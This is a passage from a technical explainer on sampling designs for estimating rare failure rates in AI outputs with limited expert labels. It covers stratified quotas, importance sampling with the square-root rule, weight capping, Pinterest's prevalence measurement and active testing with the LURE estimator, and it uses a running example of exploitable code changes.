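Suppose a pilot covers 50 changes in Medium, where the true failure rate is 1%. If the team finds no failures, it labels 50 more changes. If it finds at least one, it labels 350 more. A pilot with no failures then makes up half of the final sample, while a pilot with at least one makes up only an eighth. Because low pilot results get more weight than high ones, the team's estimate would average 0.77% over many repetitions, not 1%.

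There are two unbiased ways to use the pilot. The first counts each pilot label only for the output it describes and uses the later sample to estimate the rate for the rest of the stratum. In a large pool this is almost the same as discarding the pilot, so if the pilot took a fifth of the budget, the variance is about 25% higher than with the same quotas and no pilot. The second averages the pilot's estimate and the later one, using weights chosen before anyone has seen the pilot results.

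### A test on data that people had already labeled

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared these choices on four datasets that already had human labels. They hid the labels, revealed only those each procedure selected, and compared the resulting estimate with the average of all the labels. They repeated this thousands of times to measure each procedure's typical error.

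| Dataset | Items | What people judged | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | Which of two answers is better | Mistral and Qwen models as judges |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | Which of two answers is better | The same judges |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | Which of two answers is better | The same judges |
| AttributedQA | 1,000 for each of 19 systems | Whether the cited evidence supports the answer | An automatic attribution checker |

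The main comparisons measured other methods against the simplest design, which divided each natural group of items, such as coding or science questions, into ten strata by score and set proportional quotas. Each method could reveal a quarter of the labels. Sampling without score strata gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than this design on the three preference datasets, and more than twice as high for over half of the AttributedQA systems. The advantage of stratifying by score disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

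They then used the scores to adjust the human average. For example, if the sampled items happen to have higher scores than the rest of their stratum, the adjustment lowers the average. Even the best possible fixed adjustment, which nobody could know in advance, reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1.00–5.27%, because ten strata had already captured nearly all the useful information in the scores. With a single stratum, the same kind of adjustment could cut the error by more than a third.

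Unequal quotas had much larger effects, in both directions. The researchers estimated each stratum's standard deviation from the automatic scores and used the estimates to set Neyman-style quotas. This lowered the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, with results ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, human labels didn't vary at all in the five lowest strata, so labels were moved from there to strata where they were useful. In the worst case, the automatic checker rated the answers in the top stratum as almost certainly supported, which cut the quota there from 25 labels to five, but people agreed with the checker on only 77% of those answers.

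The same thing can happen with a code scanner that is confidently wrong about a class of changes. Making the automatic scores more extreme increased the error in 26 of 27 comparisons, and making them less extreme reduced it in 20. A team that sets quotas from a model's stated confidence should probably make it less extreme first.

Pilots gave mixed results. Liu, Zou and colleagues spent a fifth of the budget on a pilot and used it to set the remaining quotas. When they averaged all the labels together, quotas based only on the scores beat the pilot-based quotas for all 19 AttributedQA systems. Quotas halfway between the two beat the score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems, typically by about 7%, but helped in only one of eight comparisons on the preference datasets.

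The compromise also made the estimates look more certain than they were. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it only 88.09% to 93.54% of the time, depending on the system. With the unmodified pilot-based quotas, coverage was as low as 75%. The low coverage came partly from the bias of averaging in the pilot labels and partly from the instability of standard errors calculated from a few labels per stratum. For one of the unbiased methods, the estimated variance was less than half the true variance in 27% to 46% of samples, though it was correct on average because of occasional large overestimates.

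Rare failures make this second problem worse, even with fixed quotas. In the code example with Neyman quotas, about 95% of samples have no failures among the 423 labels in Low. The estimated variance for Low is then zero, although Low contributes 42% of the true variance. A team would then typically report a relative standard error of about 18% when the correct figure is 24%.

### When to start with proportional quotas

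Liu, Zou and colleagues advise teams without relevant past labels to start with proportional quotas in five to ten strata, or fewer if the budget is small. For example, with only 100 labels for HelpSteer3, using ten strata in each of its four groups left 30 of the 40 strata with two labels each. Using five strata per group gave a slightly better estimate.

That's good advice for common outcomes, which is what they studied. People's preferences were split fairly evenly between the two answers, and 71% of the best AttributedQA system's answers were supported. When every stratum's rate is between 20% and 80%, the standard deviations are all between 0.4 and 0.5. Neyman quotas then sample one stratum at most 25% more heavily than another, so proportional quotas are close to the best. In the code example, though, the standard deviation is 38 times larger in High than in Low.

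By the paper's calculations, the best possible quotas would have reduced the error by only 1% to 3% compared with proportional quotas for AlpacaFarm and Chatbot Arena. The reduction would have been 8% to 11% for HelpSteer3 and 8% to 69% for AttributedQA, where some strata had almost no variation. In the code example, Neyman quotas reduce the variance by 81%.

*When and How to Pilot* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on such gains. In an experiment with a treated and an untreated group, knowing the variances perfectly can reduce the variance of the result by at most a factor of two. If the experiment also has strata, the limit is two divided by the smallest stratum's share. For sampling a single pool, the corresponding limit relative to proportional quotas is one divided by the smallest share. Ten equal strata can therefore gain at most a factor of 10, but a design with a stratum as small as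 High could in principle gain a factor of 100. The code example gains about a factor of five because much of the variance is in Medium and Low.

Unequal quotas offer little benefit to a team measuring a common outcome, and they can make its estimate worse. When failures are rare and the risk score is reasonably good, the likely benefit outweighs that risk. The team should still give the low-scoring strata far more labels than the score alone would justify, because a confident scoring mistake there caused the poor result in the AttributedQA test.

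### Estimating the quotas with a smaller model

Another way to set quotas without expert labels is to give the same questions to a smaller, cheaper model and measure how much its answers vary in meaning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, have the small model answer each question ten times. They group the answers by meaning and calculate semantic entropy, which is zero when all ten mean the same thing and rises as they diverge. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest are split into four strata of equal size.

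The quotas also depend on self-consistency, the share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. If the average self-consistency in a stratum is aₕ, its quota is proportional to

Nₕ × (√(aₕ(1 − aₕ)) + 0.75).

The square root is a proxy for the unknown standard deviation of the larger model's errors. The constant 0.75 keeps the quota from dropping to zero in strata where the small model is always self-consistent. Experts then label a random sample from each stratum. The estimate is the usual weighted average across strata, so it is unbiased even if the small model predicts the larger model's errors poorly.

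The method was tested on four benchmarks covering academic knowledge, graduate-level science and questions about images. With 70 labels, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. On the graduate science questions, it matched the precision of 30 uniformly sampled labels with 22.

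On one benchmark, they also compared different quotas within the same strata. Averaged over five budgets, proportional quotas had 91.4% of the error of uniform sampling, their own quotas had 83.7%, and true Neyman quotas, computed from the full set of labels, had 82.8%. The gap between the last two is too small to mean much. At a budget of 100 labels, their quotas appeared to have five points less error than the true Neyman quotas, but this must be mostly simulation noise.

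The formula would help much less when failures are rare. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so the term in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no stratum can be sampled more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another. The Neyman quotas in the code example, by contrast, sample High about 38 times as heavily as Low. Even with exact standard deviations from the small model, the formula would assign about 15, 99 and 886 labels, and the relative standard error would be 47%. A smaller constant would allow more uneven quotas, but any value between 0.5 and 1 worked about equally well on their benchmark, so their results don't indicate what value would suit rare failures.

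The tests also covered only questions with answers that a program could extract and check, and Liu, Liu and colleagues say that open-ended outputs remain difficult. Code changes and laboratory protocols are open-ended, and it's much harder to decide whether ten of them mean the same thing. Using disagreement as a risk score also misses consistent mistakes. If a model writes the same insecure code all ten times, the entropy is zero, so the code would go into the stratum with the lowest apparent risk.

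## Importance sampling: unequal chances of review and the weights that correct for them

Stratified sampling gives every output in a stratum the same chance of review, so a code change that barely made it into the High stratum is as likely to reach an expert as the most suspicious change in the pool. Importance sampling uses the score to give each output its own review probability, and a random draw with that probability decides whether an expert reads it. Each label is then weighted by one divided by the output's review probability, so the label for a change that had a 20% chance of review counts as five changes in the estimate.

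The team has to set and record the review probabilities before anyone reads the outputs, because nobody can work out a weight from a label alone. The simplest way to draw the sample is to generate a random number between 0 and 1 for each output and send the output to an expert if the number is below that output's review probability. If the probabilities add up to 1,000, the team will review about 1,000 outputs, usually between 940 and 1,060. If some calculated probabilities are above 1, the team reviews all of those outputs, gives each a weight of 1, and divides the rest of the budget among the others.

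### Three estimators

Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published the first of the standard estimators in 1943. The team makes n separate draws, putting each output back into the pool after drawing it, and output i comes up on each draw with probability qᵢ. Write N for the size of the pool, and let yᵢ be 1 if output i is a failure and 0 otherwise. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) × (1/n) × Σ yᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the n draws.

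To see that it is unbiased, take a single draw. Output i comes up with probability qᵢ and contributes yᵢ/qᵢ, so the average contribution is

Σ qᵢ × (yᵢ/qᵢ) = Σ yᵢ,

which is the number of failures in the pool. Averaging n draws leaves the mean unchanged, and dividing by N gives the failure rate p.

Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson dealt in 1952 with samples in which no output appears twice. If πᵢ is the review probability of output i, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

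p̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the reviewed outputs.

Let Rᵢ be 1 if an expert reviews output i and 0 otherwise, so that its average over repeated samples is πᵢ. Then

E[Σ Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ] = Σ πᵢ × (yᵢ/πᵢ) = Σ yᵢ, summed over the whole pool.

The proof doesn't require the draws to be independent, so it also covers designs that fix the sample size in advance. When review probabilities are small, the two estimators give nearly the same answer. The calculations below use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with a separate random draw for each output.

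Both proofs cancel the probability of review, so it can't be zero. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, states that the probability must be positive wherever a failure is possible. Nobody knows in advance which outputs those are, so it is safest to give every output some chance. If the team gave Low no chance of review, the estimate would average 0.29% instead of 0.3%. It would still average 0.29% in the earlier example of a scoring program with a blind spot, where Low holds 900 failures and the true rate is 1.19%.

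A stratum can be given a zero chance of review by accident, for example when a pilot finds no failures in it. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules. YouTube uses past reviews to estimate how often videos with a given score are violations, so a range of scores with no violations on record could drop out of the sample permanently. Fitting a smooth curve to the past reviews avoids this, because the curve extrapolates from the rates at higher scores to the lower ones.

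The third estimator, named after Jaroslav Hájek and also called self-normalised, divides by the total weight in the sample instead of the known size of the pool:

p̂ = Σ (yᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (1/πᵢ), with both sums over the reviewed outputs.

Dividing the estimated number of failures in a group by the group's estimated size is useful when nobody knows the true size. For example, a team might want the failure rate among changes to payment code without knowing how many of the 100,000 changes touch payments. Experts can note which changes do as they read, and the weights then make it possible to estimate both numbers. The resulting rate has a small bias, since a ratio of two unbiased estimates is usually not quite unbiased. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) point out in *Active Risk Estimation* that the squared bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n² and the variance only in proportion to 1/n, so the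 variance dominates in all but small samples.

Self-normalising helps most when failures are common. If every output were a failure, the Hájek estimate would be 100% in every sample, while the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would vary with the total weight drawn. When failures are rare, self-normalising helps little, and with the best design for the code example it raises the variance by about 3%.

Unfinished reviews can bias any of these estimators. Confirming an exploitable change may take a day, so the reviews still pending at a deadline are likely to contain a disproportionate share of failures. Liu advises waiting until few verdicts are missing, because no reweighting corrects for verdicts whose absence depends on the label itself. If verdicts are missing only because reviewers started with the highest scores, the team can correct the bias by sorting the outputs into strata by score and applying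 the stratified estimate to the finished reviews.

### The square-root rule

When an independent random draw decides whether each output is reviewed, a failure with weight w adds w to the estimated number of failures with probability 1/w and adds 0 otherwise. The variance of its contribution is w² × (1/w) × (1 − 1/w) = w − 1. Sound outputs always add 0, so the variance of the estimate is the sum of w − 1 over all the failures in the pool.

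In a uniform sample of 1,000 from the code pool, every weight is 100. Each of the 300 failures adds 99 to the variance of the estimated failure count, for a total of 29,700. The standard error is the square root of that, 172 failures, or 57% of the true number.

The team can't choose weights for the failures directly, because it doesn't know which outputs are failures. If it has an estimate gᵢ of the probability that output i is a failure, the estimated variance is Σ gᵢ/πᵢ minus the expected number of failures. The design doesn't affect the expected number of failures, so the team's task is to choose review probabilities πᵢ that minimize Σ gᵢ/πᵢ and sum to the budget n.

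Suppose the team moves a tiny amount δ of review probability from output j to output i. The sum falls by δgᵢ/πᵢ² and rises by δgⱼ/πⱼ². Whenever those two quantities differ, some move of this kind improves the design. At the optimum, gᵢ/πᵢ² must be the same for every output, and so

πᵢ = n√gᵢ / Σ√gⱼ.

Each output's probability of review is proportional to the square root of its probability of failure. Liu derives the same rule for YouTube using Lagrange multipliers.

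This calculation for the code example assumes that the score identifies only a change's stratum and that the team knows each stratum's failure rate. The square roots of the failure rates are 0.447 for High, 0.1 for Medium and 0.0105 for Low. Summed over the strata's 1,000, 9,000 and 90,000 changes, they total 2,296. With 1,000 reviews to allocate, a change in High has a review probability of 1,000 × 0.447/2,296, or 19%. The probability is 4.4% for a change in Medium and 0.46% for one in Low.

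| | Uniform | Square root of failure probability | Proportional to failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected labels in High, Medium, Low | 10, 90, 900 | 195, 392, 413 | 667, 300, 33 |
| Weight in High | 100 | 5.1 | 1.5 |
| Weight in Medium | 100 | 23 | 30 |
| Weight in Low | 100 | 218 | 2,700 |
| Expected failures found | 3 | 43 | 136 |
| Variance of the estimated number of failures | 29,700 | 4,971 | 29,700 |
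| Relative standard error | 57% | 24% | 57% |

The square-root rule cuts the variance nearly sixfold. Its expected label counts are almost the same as the Neyman quotas of 178, 399 and 423, and it is almost as precise. The two rules agree because a stratum's standard deviation is close to the square root of its failure rate when failures are rare. Importance sampling gains more when scores differ within strata or when some outputs matter more than others.

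For an exposure-weighted rate, the same argument gives a review probability proportional to Cᵢ√gᵢ, where Cᵢ is the number of people or machines that output i reaches. If two changes are equally likely to be exploitable, one that runs on 10,000 machines should be 100 times as likely to get expert review as one that runs on 100.

### Why finding more failures doesn't help

Sampling in direct proportion to the failure probability finds 136 failures, more than three times as many as the square-root rule, but it is no more precise than a uniform sample that finds three. The two variances are equal for any pool because both designs give the same value of Σ gᵢ/πᵢ. With proportional sampling, πᵢ = ngᵢ/Σgⱼ, so every output contributes the same amount and the total is N/n times the expected number of failures, which is also the total under uniform sampling, where πᵢ = n/N.

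The failures in Low account for this. They make up one in thirty of the pool's failures, but each has a weight of 2,700, so they contribute 26,990 of the 29,700. Only about one sample in 270 contains any of them. When one appears, it adds 2.7 percentage points and brings the estimate to about 3%, ten times the true rate. The other samples average 0.29%, with a typical error of about 0.05 percentage points.

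A design that comes close 269 times out of 270 is good if Low holds only ten failures, but the 33 labels used there can't establish that. If Low held 900, about 72% of samples would contain none of them and would give an estimate of around 0.29% when the truth was 1.19%. The estimate is still unbiased, because the samples that do catch a Low failure overshoot by enough to balance the rest. The square-root rule assigns 413 labels to Low, and 98% of its samples would include at least one of the 900.

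*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that, when outcomes are unknown, outputs should be sampled in proportion to the square root of their expected squared loss. For a label that is 0 or 1, the squared loss equals the loss, so the formula reduces to √g, where g is the probability of failure. The proportional rule uses g itself, which is the average loss rather than the root mean square. That rule seems natural because, as Owen notes, the perfect design for a known outcome samples in proportion to the outcome, and the proportional rule replaces the outcome with its probability. Here the perfect design would mean reading only the failures, which would give an estimate with no variance but would require already knowing which outputs failed.

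### Working with an imperfect score

The square-root rule needs a failure probability, and a risk score often isn't one. Liu describes a common cause. When violations are rare, engineers train a classifier on a set that contains far more of them than real traffic does, and its scores come out too high. Suppose the odds of a failure were 100 times higher in a code classifier's training data than in the pool. The classifier would estimate a failure rate of 96% instead of 20% for High, 50% instead of 1% for Medium, and 1.1% instead of 0.011% for Low. The square-root rule would then assign 58 labels to High, 380 to Medium and 562 to Low, and the relative standard error would rise from 24% to 28%. Even a large error of scale does little harm, because the rule depends only on the ratios between probabilities, and taking square roots compresses those ratios.

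A score that ranks outputs wrongly does more damage. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) found that the rate of violations in Facebook's data often dropped at the very top of the score range, because the company had already removed most of the flagrant violations there and what remained was relatively harmless. A code pool that has been through an automatic security filter could easily show the same pattern. Bad actors also learn what classifiers miss, so Liu suggests relying on recent reviews or giving older ones less influence.

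Sawade and colleagues tested importance sampling on data with known labels. They estimated a spam filter's error rate on emails that arrived after its training data, using the filter's confidence to choose which emails to label. The true error rate was 2.45%, and their estimate from 70 chosen labels was about as accurate as one from 200 uniformly sampled labels. With naïve Bayes, a simple classifier that is often extremely confident when it is wrong, their design rarely selected the confident mistakes, and the estimates were worse than with uniform sampling.

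Their formula is for the self-normalised estimator, which has a slightly different optimum. The review probability is proportional to

√((1 − 2p)gᵢ + p²),

where p is the overall failure rate, which the team has to guess. An output with gᵢ = 0 still has some chance of review, because in that estimator a sound output helps to determine the denominator. The protection is thin when failures are rare. At p = 0.3%, such an output is about 150 times less likely to reach an expert than one in High.

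Marchant and Rubinstein tested importance sampling on rarer events. In one dataset, the task was to match product records from two online shops, and only about one pair in a thousand was a true match. They estimated the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches a system finds with the share of its claimed matches that are right. On that dataset, uniform sampling and stratified sampling with proportional quotas both had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the importance-sampling methods. On data with a milder imbalance, the simpler methods were competitive. Designs fixed in advance did about as well as designs that changed as labels came in, as long as the system's scores were already accurate.

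### Keeping the weights under control

A few very large weights can ruin an estimate, and evaluators have two main ways to prevent them. One is to cap the weights after the draw. Under the proportional design, each label in Low has a weight of 2,700. If the team counts no label as more than 500 outputs, the estimate falls from 3% to about 0.8% in the one sample in 270 that contains a Low failure.

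The cap biases the estimate. A Low failure has a 1 in 2,700 chance of review and now counts as 500, so on average it counts as 0.19 of a failure. The ten in Low count as 1.9, and the estimate is too low by about 8 failures out of 300. But the variance falls from 29,700 to about 3,640. Adding the squared bias of 66 gives a mean squared error of about 3,700, and the typical error falls from 57% of the true rate to 20%. On these figures the cap is worth using, and the error is smaller than under the square-root rule.

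With 900 failures in Low, however, the capped estimate would average 0.46% when the true rate is 1.19%, and the sample would give the team no reason to doubt it. Capping can only lower an estimated failure rate, so it is a poor choice for a developer who wants to show that failures are rare. Anyone who caps should at least choose the limit before seeing the labels, because afterward they could easily lower the estimate by picking a limit that reduces the weight of a single failure.

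The other way is to limit the weights when designing the sample. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed mixing the target distribution into the sampling distribution. For a plain failure rate, this means reserving part of the budget for uniform sampling. If a share λ of the labels is sampled uniformly, no weight can exceed the uniform weight divided by λ. In the code example the uniform weight is 100, so a 10% share limits the weights to 1,000 and a 50% share limits them to 200. The estimate stays unbiased because each weight uses the combined review probability.

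| Design, 1,000 expected labels | Largest weight | Relative standard error if Low holds 10 failures | If Low holds 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 57% | 29% |
| Proportional | 2,700 | 57% | 131% |
| Proportional, 10% uniform | 750 | 34% | 69% |
| Proportional, 50% uniform | 193 | 27% | 35% |
| Square root | 218 | 24% | 37% |
| Square root, 10% uniform | 195 | 24% | 35% |
| Square root, 50% uniform | 137 | 27% | 30% |

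Mixing in uniform sampling makes the proportional design workable. The square-root design needs it less because it already assigns many labels to Low. Even so, making half of the square-root sample uniform raises the relative standard error by only three percentage points if the score is good and lowers it by seven if the score has a large blind spot. Liu suggests making between 10% and 50% of the sample uniform. A share near 50% seems sensible for a team with a new, untested score.

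Half the labels amount to a uniform sample of half the size, so the variance can't be much more than double that of a full uniform sample, however bad the score is. Owen gives the general bound but notes that the uniform labels remove much of the advantage of a nearly perfect score. Marchant and Rubinstein recommend mixing because a design that is ideal for one quantity may be poor for another, and some uniform sampling makes the labels more reusable.

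### Effective sample size

Teams that use unequal weights often report an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. The usual formula, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

summed over all the labels. It equals the number of labels when the weights are equal and falls toward 1 as a single weight dominates.

The formula is good at detecting a very poor design. Owen, for example, estimates the tiny chance that a software project with ten tasks of random length will take more than 70 days. He first simulated 10,000 projects with every task four times as long on average. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one simulated project held 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked far better.

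Kish's effective sample size can be a badly wrong measure of precision for rare failures. In the code example, Kish's formula gives about 505 for the square-root design and 1,000 for the uniform sample, but the square-root design is as precise as about 6,000 uniform labels. The formula assumes that the labels are unrelated to the weights, an assumption Owen flags with a question mark. A good design deliberately gives likely failures small weights, which violates this assumption. In Owen's improved simulation, the effective sample size was about 7,470 out of 200,000, yet the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling.

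The formula is more informative when applied to the failures alone, because precision depends mostly on them. With the square-root design, the expected 43 failures are equivalent to about 17 equally weighted ones. With the proportional design, the expected 136 are equivalent to three, the same as in a uniform sample. The 1/r² rule then gives the right relative standard errors, 24% for the square-root design and 58% for the proportional design.

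Those figures come from knowing the whole pool, and a real sample can make the design look more precise than it is. A typical proportional sample contains no Low failures, and the formula applied to the failures it contains gives about 28, for a relative standard error of 19%. Stratified samples have the same problem when a stratum shows no failures, and Liu points out that importance sampling makes it worse by sampling the low-risk regions less. In Sawade and colleagues' tests, small samples regularly contained no errors, and the calculated interval shrank to a single point.

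### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest runs importance sampling on a large scale. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe has run for more than a year across several policy areas, and it estimates the exposure-weighted rate θ, with views as the exposure. Each item j gets a sampling weight, which here means its relative chance of selection and so works in the opposite direction to the weights in the estimate:

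wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε).

Cⱼ is the number of views and sⱼ is a risk score from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect selection. Setting both to 0 gives uniform sampling, and setting ν to 1 and γ to 0 samples by views alone. Pinterest uses 1 for both in production. The small constant ε guarantees every item some chance of selection. New items without a score get a typical value, such as the day's median, so they aren't left out.

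The number of items can reach tens of millions a day, so the system draws the sample in a single pass. For each item it generates a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/wⱼ, and keeps the m items with the smallest results, where m is the day's budget for labels. In the three policy areas that Dobi and colleagues list, m is 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000. To calculate the estimate, a self-normalised ratio, the system divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability, then divides the total for violating items by the total for all sampled items. The system also stores each sampled item's views by country, age of content and part of the app, so the same sample yields a separate rate for each of those groups.

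In production, adding the score to the views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in the three areas. These factors don't measure precision, as the 136 failures in the code example show. Dobi and colleagues measured precision in a simulation with 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of them violations, using 10,000 labels per sample and 500 repetitions. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Getting an interval that narrow without the score would have taken roughly 3.4 times as many labels.

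Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, and wider than with no score. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the labels, and a handful of extreme weights dominated every estimate. The average estimate over the 500 repetitions was also 7.5% off, which Dobi and colleagues attribute to the instability of a ratio based on so few effective labels.

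The square-root rule explains most of this pattern. In the simulation, the probability of a violation at low scores rises roughly as the 4.5th power of the score. The best exponent γ at low scores is therefore about half of that, or 2.25, while γ = 4 comes close to sampling in proportion to the violation probability itself. The best γ for another scoring method could be quite different, because it depends on how steeply the violation probability rises with the score. For a score that is already an accurate probability, the rule gives γ = 0.5.

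Dobi and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest γ that finds enough violations while keeping Kish's effective sample size (ESS) above a target. They calculate the target by approximating the interval's half-width as 1.96√(θ/ESS), where θ is the violation rate. In their own simulation, the ESS at γ = 1 was 43% of the number of labels, compared with 100% when sampling by views alone. The approximation therefore predicts an interval about 50% wider than sampling by views alone would give, but the simulated interval was 46% narrower. The target makes sense as a warning against extreme weights, but a team that used it to plan a budget would buy far too many labels.

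They also simulated score drift, in which a risk score gradually loses its ability to separate violations from harmless items. Moderate drift widened the interval by 27% and severe drift by 63%, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, within the noise of the simulation. Even the severely degraded score gave a slightly narrower interval than ignoring scores. Kish's effective sample size hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the problem, but the number of violations in the sample did fall. Pinterest's dashboards track both. When Pinterest updates the score, it runs the estimate with the old and new versions to check that the two estimates agree within the margin of error.

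That result is reassuring about a score that goes stale, but less so about one that misses a particular type of violation. In the severe-drift simulation, violations still had higher scores than harmless items on average. Neither condition included a type of violation that consistently gets a very low score, like the 900 failures in Low. When such a type exists, an estimate can be unbiased and still be far too low on most days. Torabi and colleagues report that even with well-chosen samples, there can be many days when reviewers at Facebook find no violations of the policies that are broken least often, at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

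Most of Pinterest's labels come from a language model that people check. Before launching a metric, the company compares the model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and with a reference set labeled by policy specialists. After launch, people review a random subsample of each day's items. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion paper from Pinterest, explains that specialists' labels are very good but tens of thousands of new ones per category would cost much more. A team that relies on biologists or security engineers therefore cannot label samples as large as Pinterest's, but the weighting works the same way with 1,000 labels.

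The weights correct for how the sample was chosen, but they also multiply labeling mistakes. In the square-root design for the code example, one sound change in Low that an expert wrongly calls exploitable adds 218 failures to the estimated total, enough to raise the estimated failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.5%. Pinterest flags days when a few heavily weighted violations dominate the estimate. It then labels the same items again and sends the most influential violations to specialists before accepting the change as real. Doing the same with expert labels takes little extra expert time, since only about one in twenty samples drawn with the square-root design contains a failure from Low.

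## Active testing: choosing the next output from the labels so far

Importance sampling fixes every review probability before the experts start reading. If the first hundred labels show that the risk score misses a certain kind of flaw, the team can't use this to choose the next nine hundred outputs. Active testing updates the review probabilities as labels arrive and adjusts the weights to account for the changes.

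*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. It relies on a surrogate, a model that predicts the expert's verdict on unreviewed outputs. For code, the surrogate might be a classifier trained on earlier reviews or a language model with some labeled examples in its prompt.

1. Fit the surrogate to the labels available so far.
2. Use its predictions to give every unreviewed output a probability of being drawn next. The probabilities add up to 1, and none of them is zero.
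3. Draw one output at random with those probabilities, and record the probability of the output drawn.
4. Send that output to an expert.
5. Add the label to the surrogate's data and start again, until the budget runs out.
6. Calculate the failure rate from the labels and the recorded probabilities.

### Why ordinary averages become biased

Experts mostly review the outputs that the surrogate rates most likely to fail, so the share of failures among reviewed outputs overestimates the failure rate across all outputs. Horvitz-Thompson weights can't correct this because they require each output's overall chance of review. That chance depends on every sequence of labels that earlier reviews might have produced, and nobody can calculate it.

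The Hansen-Hurwitz formula also fails, because it assumes that reviewed outputs go back into the pool. In active testing, draw m can only pick an unreviewed output. Dividing that output's label by N times its draw probability gives an unbiased estimate of the failures that were unreviewed before that draw, as a share of the whole pool, but leaves out the failures already found.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solve the problem by adding the known failures back. Each draw gives its own estimate of the failure rate,

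aₘ = yₘ/(N qₘ) + (failures found before draw m)/N,

where yₘ is the label and qₘ is the probability with which the output was drawn. On average the first term equals the share of the pool made up of unreviewed failures, and the second is exactly the share made up of reviewed ones. The sum therefore averages p, whatever the earlier labels were, and the team can use those labels in any way it likes to set the next probabilities. Reusing pilot labels in a stratified sample, by contrast, caused bias.

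Simply averaging the aₘ gives an unbiased estimate, but it counts early labels more than late ones, even when every draw is uniform. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth correct this with a weighted average in which later draws count for more. They call the result the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

p̂ = (1/M) × Σ vₘyₘ, summed over the M labels, with

vₘ = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1).

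N is the number of outputs in the pool, M is the number of labels in the budget (n in the earlier sections), and m is a label's position in the order of review. Just before draw m, N − m + 1 outputs are unreviewed, so (N − m + 1) qₘ is how many times more likely the draw was than under uniform sampling. In a large pool, an output that was four times more likely to be drawn gets a weight of about a quarter.

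If every draw is uniform, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), so the last bracket is zero, every weight is 1, and LURE is the plain average. If the experts label the whole pool, M equals N, so the factor N − M is zero and every weight is again 1. (The formula gives 0/0 for the last output, which also gets a weight of 1.) The estimate then equals the true rate of the pool, even if the order of review was far from random.

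The review budget, M, appears in every weight, so the team should fix it in advance. If the team stops early because of what the labels show, the estimate is no longer unbiased.

### A pool of four changes

Suppose a pool contains four code changes, A to D, of which only A is exploitable, so the failure rate is 25%. The budget covers two labels. The surrogate's risk score for A is twice its score for each of the others, so the first draw picks A with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.2. If the first draw picks one of the sound changes, the other three keep their scores, and A's probability rises to 0.5.

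A's weight is 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.4) − 1) = 0.75 if it is drawn first, and 1 + (2/2) × (1/(3 × 0.5) − 1) = 0.67 if it is drawn second. Changes that are sound add nothing to the estimate.

| Draws | Probability | Plain average | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.4 | 50% | 37.5% |
| A second | 0.3 | 50% | 33.3% |
| A not drawn | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all outcomes | | 35% | 25% |

LURE stays unbiased when the surrogate gets worse during the review. Suppose the first output reviewed is sound, and the refitted surrogate lowers A's probability of being drawn second to 0.2. A's weight is then 1.67, and drawing it gives an estimate of 83%. The estimate still averages 25%, but its standard error rises from 16 percentage points to 28, above the 25 points of uniform sampling.

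With a perfect surrogate, A would certainly be drawn first, its weight would be 0.5, and the estimate would be exactly 25%. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, drawing outputs in proportion to their true loss gives the exact answer for any number of labels. Loss is any number that measures how bad an output is. For a failure rate, it is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

### From predictions to review probabilities

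Since the true loss is unknown, Kossen and colleagues use the loss expected under the surrogate instead. The resulting acquisition rule, which sets the probability of drawing each output, depends on what the team is measuring.

- For squared error, the probability is proportional to the squared gap between the tested model's prediction and the surrogate's, plus the surrogate's own uncertainty about the answer.
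- For cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability, it is proportional to the cross-entropy between the surrogate's predictions and the model's. Experts therefore see mostly items on which the two differ or the surrogate is unsure.
- For accuracy, it is proportional to one minus the surrogate's probability that the model's answer is right.

The accuracy rule is a poor choice for rare failures because it samples in direct proportion to the probability of failure. The square-root rule is a better choice for a team that adopts the loop. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses scores that are equivalent to this rule when the label is 0 or 1.

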